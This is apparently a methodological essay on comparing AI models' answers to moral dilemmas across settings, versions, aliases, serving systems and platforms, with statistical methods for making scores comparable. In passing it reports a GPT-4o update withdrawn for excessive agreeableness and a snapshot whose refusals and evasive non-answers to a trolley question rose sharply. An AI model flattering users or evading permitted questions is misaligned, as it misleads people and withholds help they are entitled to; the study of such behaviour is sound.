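Two other settings are easy to overlook. OpenAI counts reasoning towards the maximum length of a reply, so a tester who allows only a few tokens for "yes" or "no" may get a blank reply, which would look like a refusal. The company recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. The other setting controls whether a model can use its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Models in the GPT-5.6 family do so by default, unlike earlier OpenAI models. If a tester gives one of them a whole questionnaire in a single conversation, its reasoning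 about the first dilemma may influence its verdicts on later ones.

### Equal numbers or each provider's defaults

Equal settings make most sense when a tester compares the same model on two platforms, such as Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and on Amazon Bedrock. If both run the same version, a given effort level should mean the same thing on each, and using different levels would add an avoidable difference. The same applies to temperature on models that still accept it, because the software divides the same logits by the same number.

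Setting two models to the same temperature doesn't make their answers equally random. Suppose model A's logit for yes is 0.4 higher than its logit for no, and model B's is 2 higher. At a temperature of 1, A says yes in 60% of runs and B in 88%. We can't tell from these rates whether B has a stronger preference on this dilemma or whether its training widened the gaps between all its logits, including those unrelated to morality.

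If the API allowed it, the tester could raise B's temperature to 5, and B would then also say yes in 60% of runs. But if B does have a stronger preference, this would erase the difference the test was meant to find, so no temperature is fair under both explanations.

Setting the temperature to 0 avoids this problem by recording only each model's most probable answer, but it hides how close the decision was. A model with a gap of 0.1 and one with a gap of 10 would both output "yes" in nearly every run.

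This loss matters when researchers compare models with a divided public. If 60% of people accept an act, a model with a logit gap of 0.4 matches that share almost exactly at a temperature of 1 but is 40 points off at 0. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with about 32 human judgments for each. They asked each model for as many judgments as people had given and compared the shares that found the behaviour acceptable. They tested temperatures of 0 and 1 and reported the results for 1 because the models performed better there.

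That choice suits the question, but selecting a temperature by its results makes the models look as human-like as the tested settings allow. The improvement may also be weak evidence about their moral views, since a higher temperature spreads out any model's answers. Even at temperature 1, the models often gave one dominant verdict on dilemmas that split people nearly evenly. The paper lists o1 and o3-mini among its best performers, but according to the forum table, o3-mini doesn't accept a temperature setting, so its results at "0" and "1" may have come from the same setting.

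Default settings are useful for comparison because most developers and users get them and every model accepts them. But a provider can choose different defaults for two models, or change them between versions. When a request doesn't specify an effort level, Opus 5 runs at "high" and Opus 5.5 runs at "medium". A tester who compares the two at their defaults could mistake an effect of effort for a change in moral judgment.

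Setting both models to "high" wouldn't make them equal either. Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. OpenAI describes its effort levels as guidance and says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. An effort label such as "medium" is therefore even less comparable between companies than a temperature, which is used in a known formula.

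Default settings are right for comparing products as their providers supply them, and matched settings are right for comparing one model on two platforms. Neither is enough to show that one company's model is inherently more utilitarian than another's, because neither makes the models equally random or gives them equal amounts of reasoning. Such a claim is more convincing if the same model comes out ahead at several settings, as Mistral did against DeepSeek in the insider-trading test. Testers can still vary the effort level on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they can no longer test either model without reasoning.

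## Whether a named model stays the same over time

A tester who repeats a dilemma with identical settings may get a different score a month later. The provider may have released a new version under a new name, as OpenAI did when GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5. It may have pointed an alias that developers were already using to a new model. Or it may have kept the same snapshot but changed the serving system, meaning the hardware, software and filters it uses to run the model.

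A new name is easy to notice, but the other two changes can happen while the name stays the same. Researchers often test different platforms on different dates, so an apparent difference between platforms may be due to changes over time.

### New versions under new names

The Moral Machine study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto includes several successive versions of the same models. Newer models have since replaced all of them, but the results show how much a moral profile can change from one version to the next. The table lists some of the largest changes in AMCE, which measures how strongly an attribute affects whom a model spares.

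| Model and preference | Earlier version | Later version | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, lawful over unlawful | 0.7 (March 2023) | About 0 | 0.3–0.4 |
| GPT-3.5, women over men | 0.5 (March 2023) | 0.2 (January 2024) | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, fit over less fit | −0.2 (March 2023) | 0.1 (January 2024) | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, pedestrians over passengers | −0.7 (Preview and 001) | 0.7 (002) | 0.1 |

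In scenarios that set pedestrians against passengers, Gemini went from sparing the pedestrians in about 15% of cases to sparing them in about 85%. If a paper names only "Gemini 1.5 Flash", readers can't tell which preference to expect. GPT-4, by contrast, hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024.

With at least 10,000 scenarios for each of these versions, sampling error can't explain such changes, but position bias might explain part of them. The study generated its scenarios by the same method as Takemoto's earlier study, and Oh and Demberg found that earlier dataset to be unbalanced. In that dataset, switching from always choosing the first option to always choosing the second would move the AMCE for group size by 1.0. A similar imbalance between passengers and pedestrians could account for much, but not all, of Gemini's change of 1.4.

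A summary score can hide changes like these. GPT-3.5's distance from human preferences stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across versions, but the March 2023 and January 2024 versions were about as far from each other as either was from human preferences. The three changes in the table alone put them √(0.7² + 0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.8, apart.

Updates also didn't reliably bring models closer to human answers. The distance from human answers rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1 of Llama's 8B model, and from 1.1 to 2.0 over three versions of Google's small Gemma model. A model with no preferences would have a distance of about 1.1 to 1.2, judging by the rounded human values in the paper. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, then rose to 1.0 with an October 2024 update that kept the 3.5 name.

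*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (Rashid, Skelly and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, both long superseded, on the Moral Competence Test. The test has two dilemmas, one about a doctor considering euthanasia and one about workers who act illegally against their company. For each dilemma, the respondent rates six arguments for the act and six against it on a scale from −4 to +4. Each set of six has one argument for each of Kohlberg's stages.

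The main result is the C-index, which runs up to 100. It is higher the more ratings depend on an argument's stage rather than on which side the argument supports. Someone who gives +4 to every argument for their own side and −4 to every argument against it gets the lowest possible score, even if their principles are firm.

ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 19.3 and ChatGPT 4 averaged 29.0 over 50 runs each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 14 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points for both versions. If the scores follow a bell curve, a tester who ran each version once would find that ChatGPT 3.5 scored higher about 27% of the time.

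Despite this gap in scores, both versions gave higher ratings to the arguments for the doctor's act and against the workers' act, so the overall leaning on each dilemma stayed the same.

Rashid and colleagues collected answers from the ChatGPT website between May and July 2023. In the Moral Machine study, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 had a very different profile from the March one. If OpenAI also changed the model on the website that June, the 50 runs labelled "ChatGPT 3.5" could come from two models. Rashid's team recorded an internal model name, but it has no date, so readers can't check whether the model changed.

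### A new model behind an old alias

The clearest example of a change behind an alias comes from Kirgis and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT's responses to delusions. They tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with its mid-August results on SpiralBench, the benchmark on which they had based their method. The August test took place shortly after GPT-5's release.

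To make the two tests comparable, the researchers used only the 14 opening messages that both shared. GPT-5 graded the replies on each date, using the same 1-to-3 strength ratings as the human graders. The researchers again compared the average totals per turn. For example, a reply with one mild (1) and one strong (3) instance of flattery would add 4 to the negative total for its turn.

In August, the total for negative behaviours was roughly ten times the total for positive ones. In October, the positive total was larger, and the researchers describe the difference as of the same order of magnitude. The size of the reversal depends on the grader. In the human graders' October totals, positive behaviours still outweighed negative ones, but only by 2.6 to 1.

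A change in the test itself is an unlikely cause. SpiralBench used the providers' own APIs and Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter, which could have made some difference. But Kirgis and colleagues made the same comparison for the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, and its results were about the same on both dates. A problem with the grader, the simulated user or the API route would probably have affected both models.

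OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* offer a possible explanation. On 3 October 2025, the company began rolling out an updated GPT-5 Instant trained to recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and refer people to crisis services. De-escalation and referral are two of the four behaviours that the audit counts as positive. But Kirgis and colleagues don't make this connection, and the entry mentions only ChatGPT users. The update could have caused the reversal only if it had reached the API before they ran their tests.

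If the update was the cause, the result may have little bearing on moral dilemmas. OpenAI would have changed the behaviour that the audit measured, and a model's responses to mania can improve while its answers to trolley problems stay the same. Still, OpenAI has changed behaviour closer to moral judgment without changing a model's name. On 29 April 2025, it withdrew a recent GPT-4o update because the model had become too agreeable. While that update was live, ChatGPT might have judged more of the Reddit narrators not at fault than it would have a week later.

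The release notes contain several other changes of this kind:

| Date | Change under an unchanged name |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking gets less thinking time at three settings, one of them by mistake |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant gets a new system prompt for its personality |
| 4 February 2026 | OpenAI corrects the mistake of 10 January |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant changes in ChatGPT and the API, including how it answers requests for advice |
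| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gets a different follow-up tone |

Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 Thinking at the "Extended" setting between 10 January and 4 February therefore got less reasoning than that setting had previously provided. Wang and colleagues compared the GPT-5.3 Instant app with its API alias over three months, and the March update came early in that period. They sent requests to both at nearly the same time, which limited the risk that the update would distort the comparison.

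Some aliases leave out even the model's generation. In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through the API as "chat-latest", according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*. If a paper names its model only as "chat-latest", readers also need the date to tell which model it used.

In the ChatGPT app, a model's name and the date may not be enough to identify which version answered. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an unofficial copy of the company's announcements, an update on 29 October 2026 made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, but those users get the updated version after they reach their message limit, so a tester who sends a long series of dilemmas could receive answers from both.

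### A fixed snapshot with a changing score

Himmelreich's replication of the trolley study found large changes in a dated snapshot's answers too, although a snapshot should prevent such changes because the provider doesn't replace the model. He sent the original prompt to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot Pfeffer and colleagues had used, with the same default settings. The API's replies confirmed the model version each time.

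| | Original study | 5 March 2026 | 14 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Yes | 41.5% | 30.3% | 14% |
| No | 30.7% | 20.7% | 17% |
| Evasive | 26.1% | 35.3% | 48% |
| Refused | 1.7% | 13.7% | 21% |
| Yes, as a share of yes and no | 57% | 59% | 45% |

If the replies are independent, a gap as large as the one between the two March results would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. A gap as large as the one between the original study and the 5 March result would be even rarer.

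Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o answered. Non-answers rose from 28% to 49% and then to 69%. Among explicit answers, the share of yeses was almost the same in the original study and on 5 March. It was lower on 14 March, but with only 31 explicit answers that day, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 62%. The data are therefore compatible with a model that became less likely to answer while its balance between yes and no stayed the same.

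Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model, but he can't rule out other changes to the serving system. A separate filter that blocks replies would explain the extra refusals, but it would explain the extra evasive replies less well, because they look more like the model's own text. Added instructions or quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and computing time) could produce the evasive replies, but there is no direct evidence for either.

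GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, three weeks before Himmelreich's first test, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI might then have moved the remaining API traffic to different servers, which could have affected the answers, but this is speculation and wouldn't explain why they changed again between 5 and 14 March.

The other models' answers changed much less over those nine days. GPT-4o-mini said yes to the trolley prompt in 99% of runs on the first date and 100% on the second, and o3-mini refused the footbridge prompt in 89% and then 86%. Their serving systems may still have changed, because the same change can shift a model's answers a lot when they are mixed and very little when they are nearly unanimous. GPT-4o's drop from 30% to 14% lowered the log-odds of yes (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of any other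 answer) by about 1. The same fall in log-odds would lower a rate of 99% only to 97%.

Sending more requests on the same day wouldn't have revealed the problem. Himmelreich reports that the rates were stable within each session, and with 1,000 requests the standard error on 5 March was only 1.5 points. But the three yes rates in the table have a standard deviation of about 14 points. This figure is rough because it comes from only three sessions, but it suggests that a narrow confidence interval from a single day can greatly understate how much the score will vary over a year.

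### What a system fingerprint could have shown

OpenAI's API returns a code called the system fingerprint with each response. According to Himmelreich, it identifies the backend configuration that produced the response, and it can change even when the model version stays the same. He didn't record it in either session, and he recommends recording it in future studies.

Invented figures show how the fingerprint might have helped. Suppose that on 5 March, 600 of the 1,000 replies had fingerprint A and a yes rate of 40%, and 400 had fingerprint B and a yes rate of 16%. The overall rate would be 30.4%. If all the replies on 14 March had fingerprint B, a yes rate of 14% would be unsurprising, and the backend would be the most likely cause of the drop. Because both configurations were in use on 5 March, the date couldn't explain the difference between them.

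Even then, the code wouldn't have shown what differed between A and B. The difference could have been in the hardware, the software or the precision of the calculations, and only OpenAI could say which. Two different codes, one on each date, would have been weaker evidence, because anything else that changed in those nine days could also have been the cause.

An unchanged fingerprint would have been evidence against the kinds of changes it covers, but it would not have proved that two tests ran on the same system. OpenAI decides which changes produce a new fingerprint, and a change to a content filter that runs separately from the model might not produce one. The fingerprint is also available only through the API, so it can't help someone who tests the ChatGPT app.

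### When a model is no longer available

Because OpenAI had retired o1-mini, Himmelreich could repeat only half of the original comparison. In the footbridge case, o1-mini had refused 33% of requests, while o3-mini, its closest successor, refused 89%. The two models may differ, or whatever made GPT-4o answer less often may have affected the reasoning models too. Running o1-mini again in March 2026 would have helped separate these explanations, but nobody outside OpenAI could do that.

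OpenAI often removes a model from the app and the API at different times. The dates for GPT-4.5 and o3 are the ones it announced in May 2026.

| Model | Removal from ChatGPT | API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | Remained available |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | Removed earlier |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | Remained available |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | Remained available |

An old model is sometimes removed from the API before it is removed from the chat app. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* notes that GPT-4.5 had already left the API when OpenAI announced its removal from ChatGPT. Between the two removals, researchers could test it only through the app.

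By contrast, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, as Releasebot's copy of the release notes confirms. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* had reported that developers would keep their access. People who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a subscription also lost GPT-5.5, while those who connect with an API key could keep it.

Researchers can still collect new API scores for GPT-5.5, but they can no longer check whether those scores match the app's. Any claim that results from one apply to the other now depends on app data collected before 14 October. Himmelreich's GPT-4o results have a similar problem, because he tested the model when most ChatGPT users could no longer choose it.

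Retiring a model can also interfere with a test in progress. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. A tester running a questionnaire in one long chat could have started with one model and finished with another.

### Open weights and their hosts

Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, so the developer can't retire or replace that copy. A researcher who runs the model on their own hardware can also hold constant the software, the numerical precision and every instruction the model receives. If an answer rate then fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, the researcher could examine the whole system for the cause.

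OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for both local and hosted use. Many researchers don't have the hardware to run large models, so they use a hosting company and depend on its serving system. Two hosts can offer the same weights but quantize them differently, use different default temperatures or add different filters. They may also use different templates to mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins.

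Quantization alone could change a model's answer to a dilemma when "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely. Suppose a model's logit for "yes" is 0.1 higher than its logit for "no" on one host, and coarser rounding on another host makes it 0.1 lower. At temperature 0, the first host returns "yes" and the second "no" in nearly every run. At temperature 1, the "yes" rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, a difference that a test with 100 runs would usually miss. The effect on a whole questionnaire depends on how many of its dilemmas are this close and whether the rounding errors tend to favour one answer.

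A service such as OpenRouter adds another source of variation, because it can send requests for the same open-weight model to different hosts. A tester who doesn't fix the host may get responses from several hosts in one run. Measuring how much the model's answers to moral dilemmas vary by host would require running the same test on several hosts and on a reference copy of the weights.

Researchers can retest a preserved open-weight model years later to see whether a result about that model holds up, but this can't replace a test of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. For example, OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so researchers can't use this method to check whether GPT-4o was ever as willing to pull the lever as the original study suggested.

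## Methods for making scores comparable

A tester can remove some of these distortions by designing the test well, but can only measure others. The design comes first because no analysis can separate the effects of two causes that always changed together.

### Choosing the target

The tester first has to decide whether the score should describe a model or a product. Comparing the moral advice that ChatGPT and Claude users get requires testing the apps. If the tester wants to know whether training made one model stricter than the other, they need to use the APIs, with dated snapshots and the same instructions for both models.

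The choice between studying a model and comparing products also determines what counts as error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats a change in the system prompt, the tools or the surrounding software as another variant of the prompt. Researchers want to average over such variants when they study a model, but to keep the differences between them when they compare products.

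A clear target stops a tester from using API scores to answer a question about an app, but it doesn't reduce bias in the scores.

### Balancing order and labels

Counterbalancing means presenting each answer equally often in each position and under each label. For a yes-or-no dilemma, half the requests would offer "Yes or No" and half "No or Yes". Five verdicts can appear in 120 orders, but five orders are enough to put each verdict in each position once. The tester can start with ABCDE and move the first verdict to the end each time, although B then comes right after A in four of the five orders.

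Some researchers shuffle the options at random instead. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, running each version of a dilemma ten times at a temperature of 1 and shuffling the action labels on every run. With two options and ten runs, random shuffling produces a 5–5 split 25% of the time and a split of 8–2 or worse 11% of the time. These imbalances mostly cancel over 90 dilemmas, but the score for a single dilemma can retain some position bias. Rotating the options in a fixed pattern avoids this without adding runs.

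Balancing the option order fully corrects for position bias only if the bias raises the yes rate in one order by as much as it lowers it in the other, which isn't the case when the bias is strong. Suppose two models both slightly prefer yes, giving it a logit 0.4 higher than no. Model A ignores the order of the options and says yes 60% of the time. In model B, the option listed first gains 3 logits over the other. B says yes in 97% of runs when "yes" comes first and in 7% when it comes second, for an average of 52%. A therefore appears to favour the act more than B does, although the two differ only in position bias. Testers should report the score for each order as well as the average.

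### Crossing platforms with wordings

Scores from two platforms aren't comparable if the platforms receive different questions, even when the options are balanced. A crossed design avoids this problem by giving every platform every wording of every dilemma. Himmelreich used this design with GPT-4o and o3 in the trolley study that reexamined the supposed utilitarian turn. The table gives the two models' yes rates over 100 requests per cell and the gap between them in percentage points.

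| Wording | GPT-4o | o3 | Gap (o3 − GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 86% | 72 |
| Reversed options | 14% | 94% | 80 |
| Described | 100% | 94% | −6 |
| Permissible | 99% | 97% | −2 |

If one research group had tested GPT-4o with the first two wordings and another had tested o3 with the last two, they would have found average yes rates of 14% for GPT-4o and 95.5% for o3, a gap of 81.5 points. If they had swapped wordings, GPT-4o's rate would have been 9.5 points higher than o3's. In either case, the groups could not have told from their results how much of the gap came from the wording.

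When the tester compares the models within each wording, any shift that affects both models equally cancels out. An unequal shift remains, which is why the gap in the table falls from 80 points to below zero.

A tester can cross some prompt changes with every dilemma, such as moving the instructions or changing the answer labels in the same way for all of them. A paraphrase of the trolley story can't be used for a story about a lost wallet, so statisticians call paraphrases nested within the items. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt, uses a nested analysis for this kind of design. This analysis shows how much rewording matters in total, but not whether one style of rewording has the same effect on every item.

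Platforms also limit which combinations of conditions a tester can run. Testers can't replace the system prompt in a chat app, so comparing the app with an API requires protocols that work on both.

### What four wordings can support

A tester who had used only Himmelreich's first wording would have found a 72-point gap between the two models. With 100 requests per model, the gap's standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86/100 + 0.86 × 0.14/100), or 4.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10 points, which covers chance variation between requests with that wording in that session but not the effect of asking the question differently.

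For a claim about trolley questions in general, the tester could treat the four wordings as a sample from all the ways of asking:

1. The mean gap is (72 + 80 − 6 − 2)/4, or 36 points.
2. The four gaps have a standard deviation of 46.3 points.
3. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 23.2 points.
4. With only four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the margin is about 74 points.

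The interval runs from −38 to 110 points, although a gap between two percentages can't exceed 100. The method assumes the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, but two are above 70 and two are close to zero. Cutting the interval off at 100 would hide the impossible values without making the assumption fit any better.

The four wordings are also not a random sample, since Himmelreich chose three of them to test particular suspicions about the original prompt. Messing's method requires that all wordings measure the same thing, with the task and the answer format unchanged, but "Is it morally permissible?" is arguably a different question from "Should I?" Without the "morally permissible" wording, the mean gap is 49 points and the margin grows to 118, so the remaining three wordings support no general claim.

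Even with a million requests per wording in each cell, the standard error would stay near 23 points, because almost all the spread comes from the wordings. To reduce the margin of error to 10 points, a tester would need over 80 wordings with a similar spread.

The tester could also limit the claim to these four wordings. The mean gap is then 36 points with a margin of about 3.5, because the only remaining uncertainty comes from variation between repeated requests. But the mean doesn't describe the gap under any of the four wordings, and the margin doesn't apply to a fifth. It is more useful to report the four gaps separately and to note that GPT-4o gave no clear answer to about 70% of the requests used to calculate the two large gaps.

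### Interleaving platforms and repeating on several days

If a tester finishes one platform before starting the next, anything that changes in the meantime looks like a difference between platforms. Suppose a judge model scores the replies and becomes one point harsher with each block of requests. In the order A, A, B, B, platform A gets blocks 1 and 2 and platform B gets blocks 3 and 4, which creates a false gap of 2 points. The order A, B, B, A removes the false gap because both platforms have an average position of 2.5.

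The A, B, B, A pattern cancels steady changes that affect both platforms, such as drift in the judge. It can't cancel a change at one provider, because an update to OpenAI's servers has no effect on Anthropic's. If platform B gets steadily milder while A stays the same, the pattern gives the gap at the midpoint of the test. If B changes abruptly between its two blocks, the pattern averages two different versions of B. Wang and colleagues synchronised their requests to within seconds, but a gap measured at one moment may not last.

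Repeating the test on several days shows how long a result lasts. If a model's yes rate averages 30% and has a standard deviation between sessions of 14 points, roughly GPT-4o's figure on the trolley prompt, a score from 1,000 requests in one session has a standard error of √(14² + 1.45²), or about 14 points. Spreading the same 1,000 requests over ten sessions reduces the standard error to √(14²/10 + 1.45²), or about 4.7 points.

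That calculation assumes independent sessions. Sessions on ten consecutive days may all fall between two updates, in which case they amount to little more than one session. Sessions several weeks apart would show more about the stability of the score, although by then the provider may have replaced the model. Repeating the sessions also can't show why a score changed.

### Finding where the variation comes from

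With wordings, days and repeats in the design, a tester can work out which of them contributes most to the error. Generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with several raters, items and occasions, divides the variance of the scores among these sources. For a test with N dilemmas, V wordings of each and R repeats, the variance of the average score is:

Variance = σ²_dilemma / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_dilemma×wording / (N × V) + σ²_repeat / (N × V × R)

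Each σ² is the variance from one source. The third term covers wordings that affect some dilemmas more than others. Adding repeats reduces only the last term, so sending the same prompt 1,000 times does not reduce error from the wording. Messing's full formula adds terms for temperature and for the choice of model or judge. A term for days could be added in the same way.

To find out whether a test can tell platforms apart, the tester calculates a generalisability coefficient. If only the wording varies, it is:

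G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×wording / V)

It is close to 1 when the models keep the same gap under other wordings, and close to 0 when the gaps depend on which wordings the tester happened to use. The trolley figures show how the calculation works:

1. The four gaps have a variance of 2,147 squared points. Each gap combines the departures of two models, so the variance for one model is half of that, or 1,073.
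2. The models' average yes rates are 56.75% and 92.75%. Two values 36 points apart have a variance of 36²/2, or 648.
3. The wordings would produce some of that variance even if the models had no lasting difference. Their expected contribution is 1,073/4, or 268. Subtracting it leaves 380 for the models.
4. G is therefore 380/(380 + 1,073), or 0.26, with one wording. It rises to 0.59 with four and 0.88 with 20.

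These values illustrate the method rather than measure anything precisely, because two models are far too few to estimate a variance between models. The 1,073 also includes a little noise from repeated requests. (The stability measure of Libert and colleagues subtracts such noise.)

Even with six models, the estimate of G can be very uncertain. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four safety benchmarks in four set-ups. One set-up was a direct API call, and the others used software that added steps, such as using a critic or dividing the task among several calls. G for a composite safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Because the composite could be nearly useless or quite reliable, Gringras argues against using it to decide whether to release a model.

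Messing found that the main source of error can differ greatly between tests. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judge models rated 141 replies. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7%. The average effect of the prompt's wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no judge, differences between questions within the same subject category accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and all the effects of wording together accounted for 2.7%.

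Wording can still matter a great deal in moral dilemmas, as GPT-4o's trolley answers show. In other studies, too, the shares of variance depended on what the tester measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, but only 4% in how many it produced. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared seven providers' models as raters of the same texts and found that only 13% of the variance in integrity ratings came from the texts.

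Messing recommends a small pilot study that crosses the factors most likely to matter, then a larger test, with the budget spent on the largest sources of error. On AILuminate, moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only a further 5%. In a moral test that asks for free-form advice, adding judges may likewise help more than adding repeats.

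Like other measures of reliability, the analysis can't detect an error that all the wordings or all the judges share.

### Whether the items measure the same thing

A reliable gap can still be misleading if the questions work differently on the two platforms. Psychologists call the absence of such differences measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, defines it as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), meaning that respondents with the same level of a trait ξ should have the same distribution of answers X, regardless of their group g.

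Researchers usually test this by modelling each answer as x = τ + λξ + ε. For a Loyalty vignette, ξ is how strictly the respondent judges disloyalty in general. The loading λ is how much the rating rises with that strictness, the intercept τ is the starting level, and ε is noise. There are four levels of invariance:

| Level | What must be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait |
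| Metric | The loadings as well |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well |
| Residual | The variance of the noise as well |

Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. Suppose a vignette has a loading of 0.8 both in an app and through an API, but an intercept of 1.0 in the app and 1.3 through the API. Respondents with a strictness of 1 would give a rating of 1.8 in the app and 2.1 through the API. A tester who compared the averages would mistake the difference in intercepts for a difference in strictness. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls direct comparisons between groups uninterpretable until researchers have established scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers on an ordered scale.

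Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested invariance between people and models. They gave models information about real people, such as their earlier survey answers, and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. Gemma 4 31B's answers grouped the questions into the expected five traits whatever information it received, and other models' answers did so less consistently. But no comparison between models and people reached metric invariance, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings. So similar average scores would not have shown that the questionnaire measured the same traits in both groups.

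High internal consistency is not enough to make a chatbot's moral profile comparable with a human average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable, although the models' answers lacked the structure found in human answers. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points.

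Testing invariance between two platforms is much harder. The method needs many respondents who differ in the trait, but 500 runs of one chatbot are 500 answers from one respondent, so most of their variation is noise. Zhang and Ma avoided this problem by having each model imitate many people. A tester could do the same in an app and through an API, but would then learn how well the questions work for imitated people, not for the chatbot's own judgments. Testing many models both ways would be better, though the seven systems in Wang and colleagues' audit would be too few.

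A related method looks for single items that behave differently. An item shows differential item functioning if respondents with the same overall level of the trait, but from different groups, have different chances of giving a certain answer. A simple test fits this equation to each item:

log-odds of yes = a + bθ + cP

Here θ is the respondent's overall level, estimated from the other items, and P is 0 for the API and 1 for the app. If c is clearly nonzero, the platform affects this item more than the rest of the test predicts. For example, an app's instructions about contested topics might lower the yes rate on a question about euthanasia but not on one about a lost wallet. If the API's yes rate is 50% and c is −1.5, the app's rate will be 18%.

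*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used this kind of analysis to compare versions of language-model benchmarks in different languages. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems, differed significantly from their English versions in relative difficulty. For MMLU, the figure was 31.8%, with an average shift of 1.50 logits across the items tested. Translating a question changes it more than moving it from an API to an app, so these rates don't predict how many moral items would differ between platforms. They do show that items can look equivalent to a translator and still differ in relative difficulty for the models.

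Once testers have found such items, they can report the scores with and without them. But the method can't detect a shift that affects the whole test. If an app's system prompt makes answers equally milder on every dilemma, θ falls and no single item stands out.

### Showing that two scores are close enough

Sometimes the tester hopes to find no difference, for instance to justify using an API in place of an app. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small test may fail to detect even a large difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with smaller versions of models meant to perform as well as the originals, recommends an equivalence test instead.

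The tester chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter for the study, and then runs two one-sided tests of whether the true difference is above the negative margin and below the positive one. The scores count as equivalent if both tests are significant. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

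Suppose an app says yes to a dilemma in 60% of runs and an API in 58%, and the margin is 10 points:

| Runs on each platform | Difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | −9.4 to 13.4 | Not established |
| 500 | 2 points | −3.1 to 7.1 | Yes |

The difference isn't significant in either row, but only the larger test provides evidence that it is small.

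Two scores can also differ by a statistically significant amount and still be equivalent, if the difference is reliably within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle, and each model's scores in the two languages were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. In a closer comparison of matched puzzles, four models had a detectable difference between languages, but it was never more than 4.8 points.

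Gringras set a stricter margin of 2 points before collecting the data. Two of the three set-ups that added steps to a direct API call lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points each. Both differences were statistically significant but small enough for the scores to count as equivalent.

However, these were averages over six models and four benchmarks, and opposite effects can cancel in an average. The third set-up, which divided each question among several calls, lowered Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change for those two models is only 1 point, so a large enough test would show equivalence within 2 points even though the software changed both scores substantially. A tester who wants to claim that scores transfer should therefore test each model separately.

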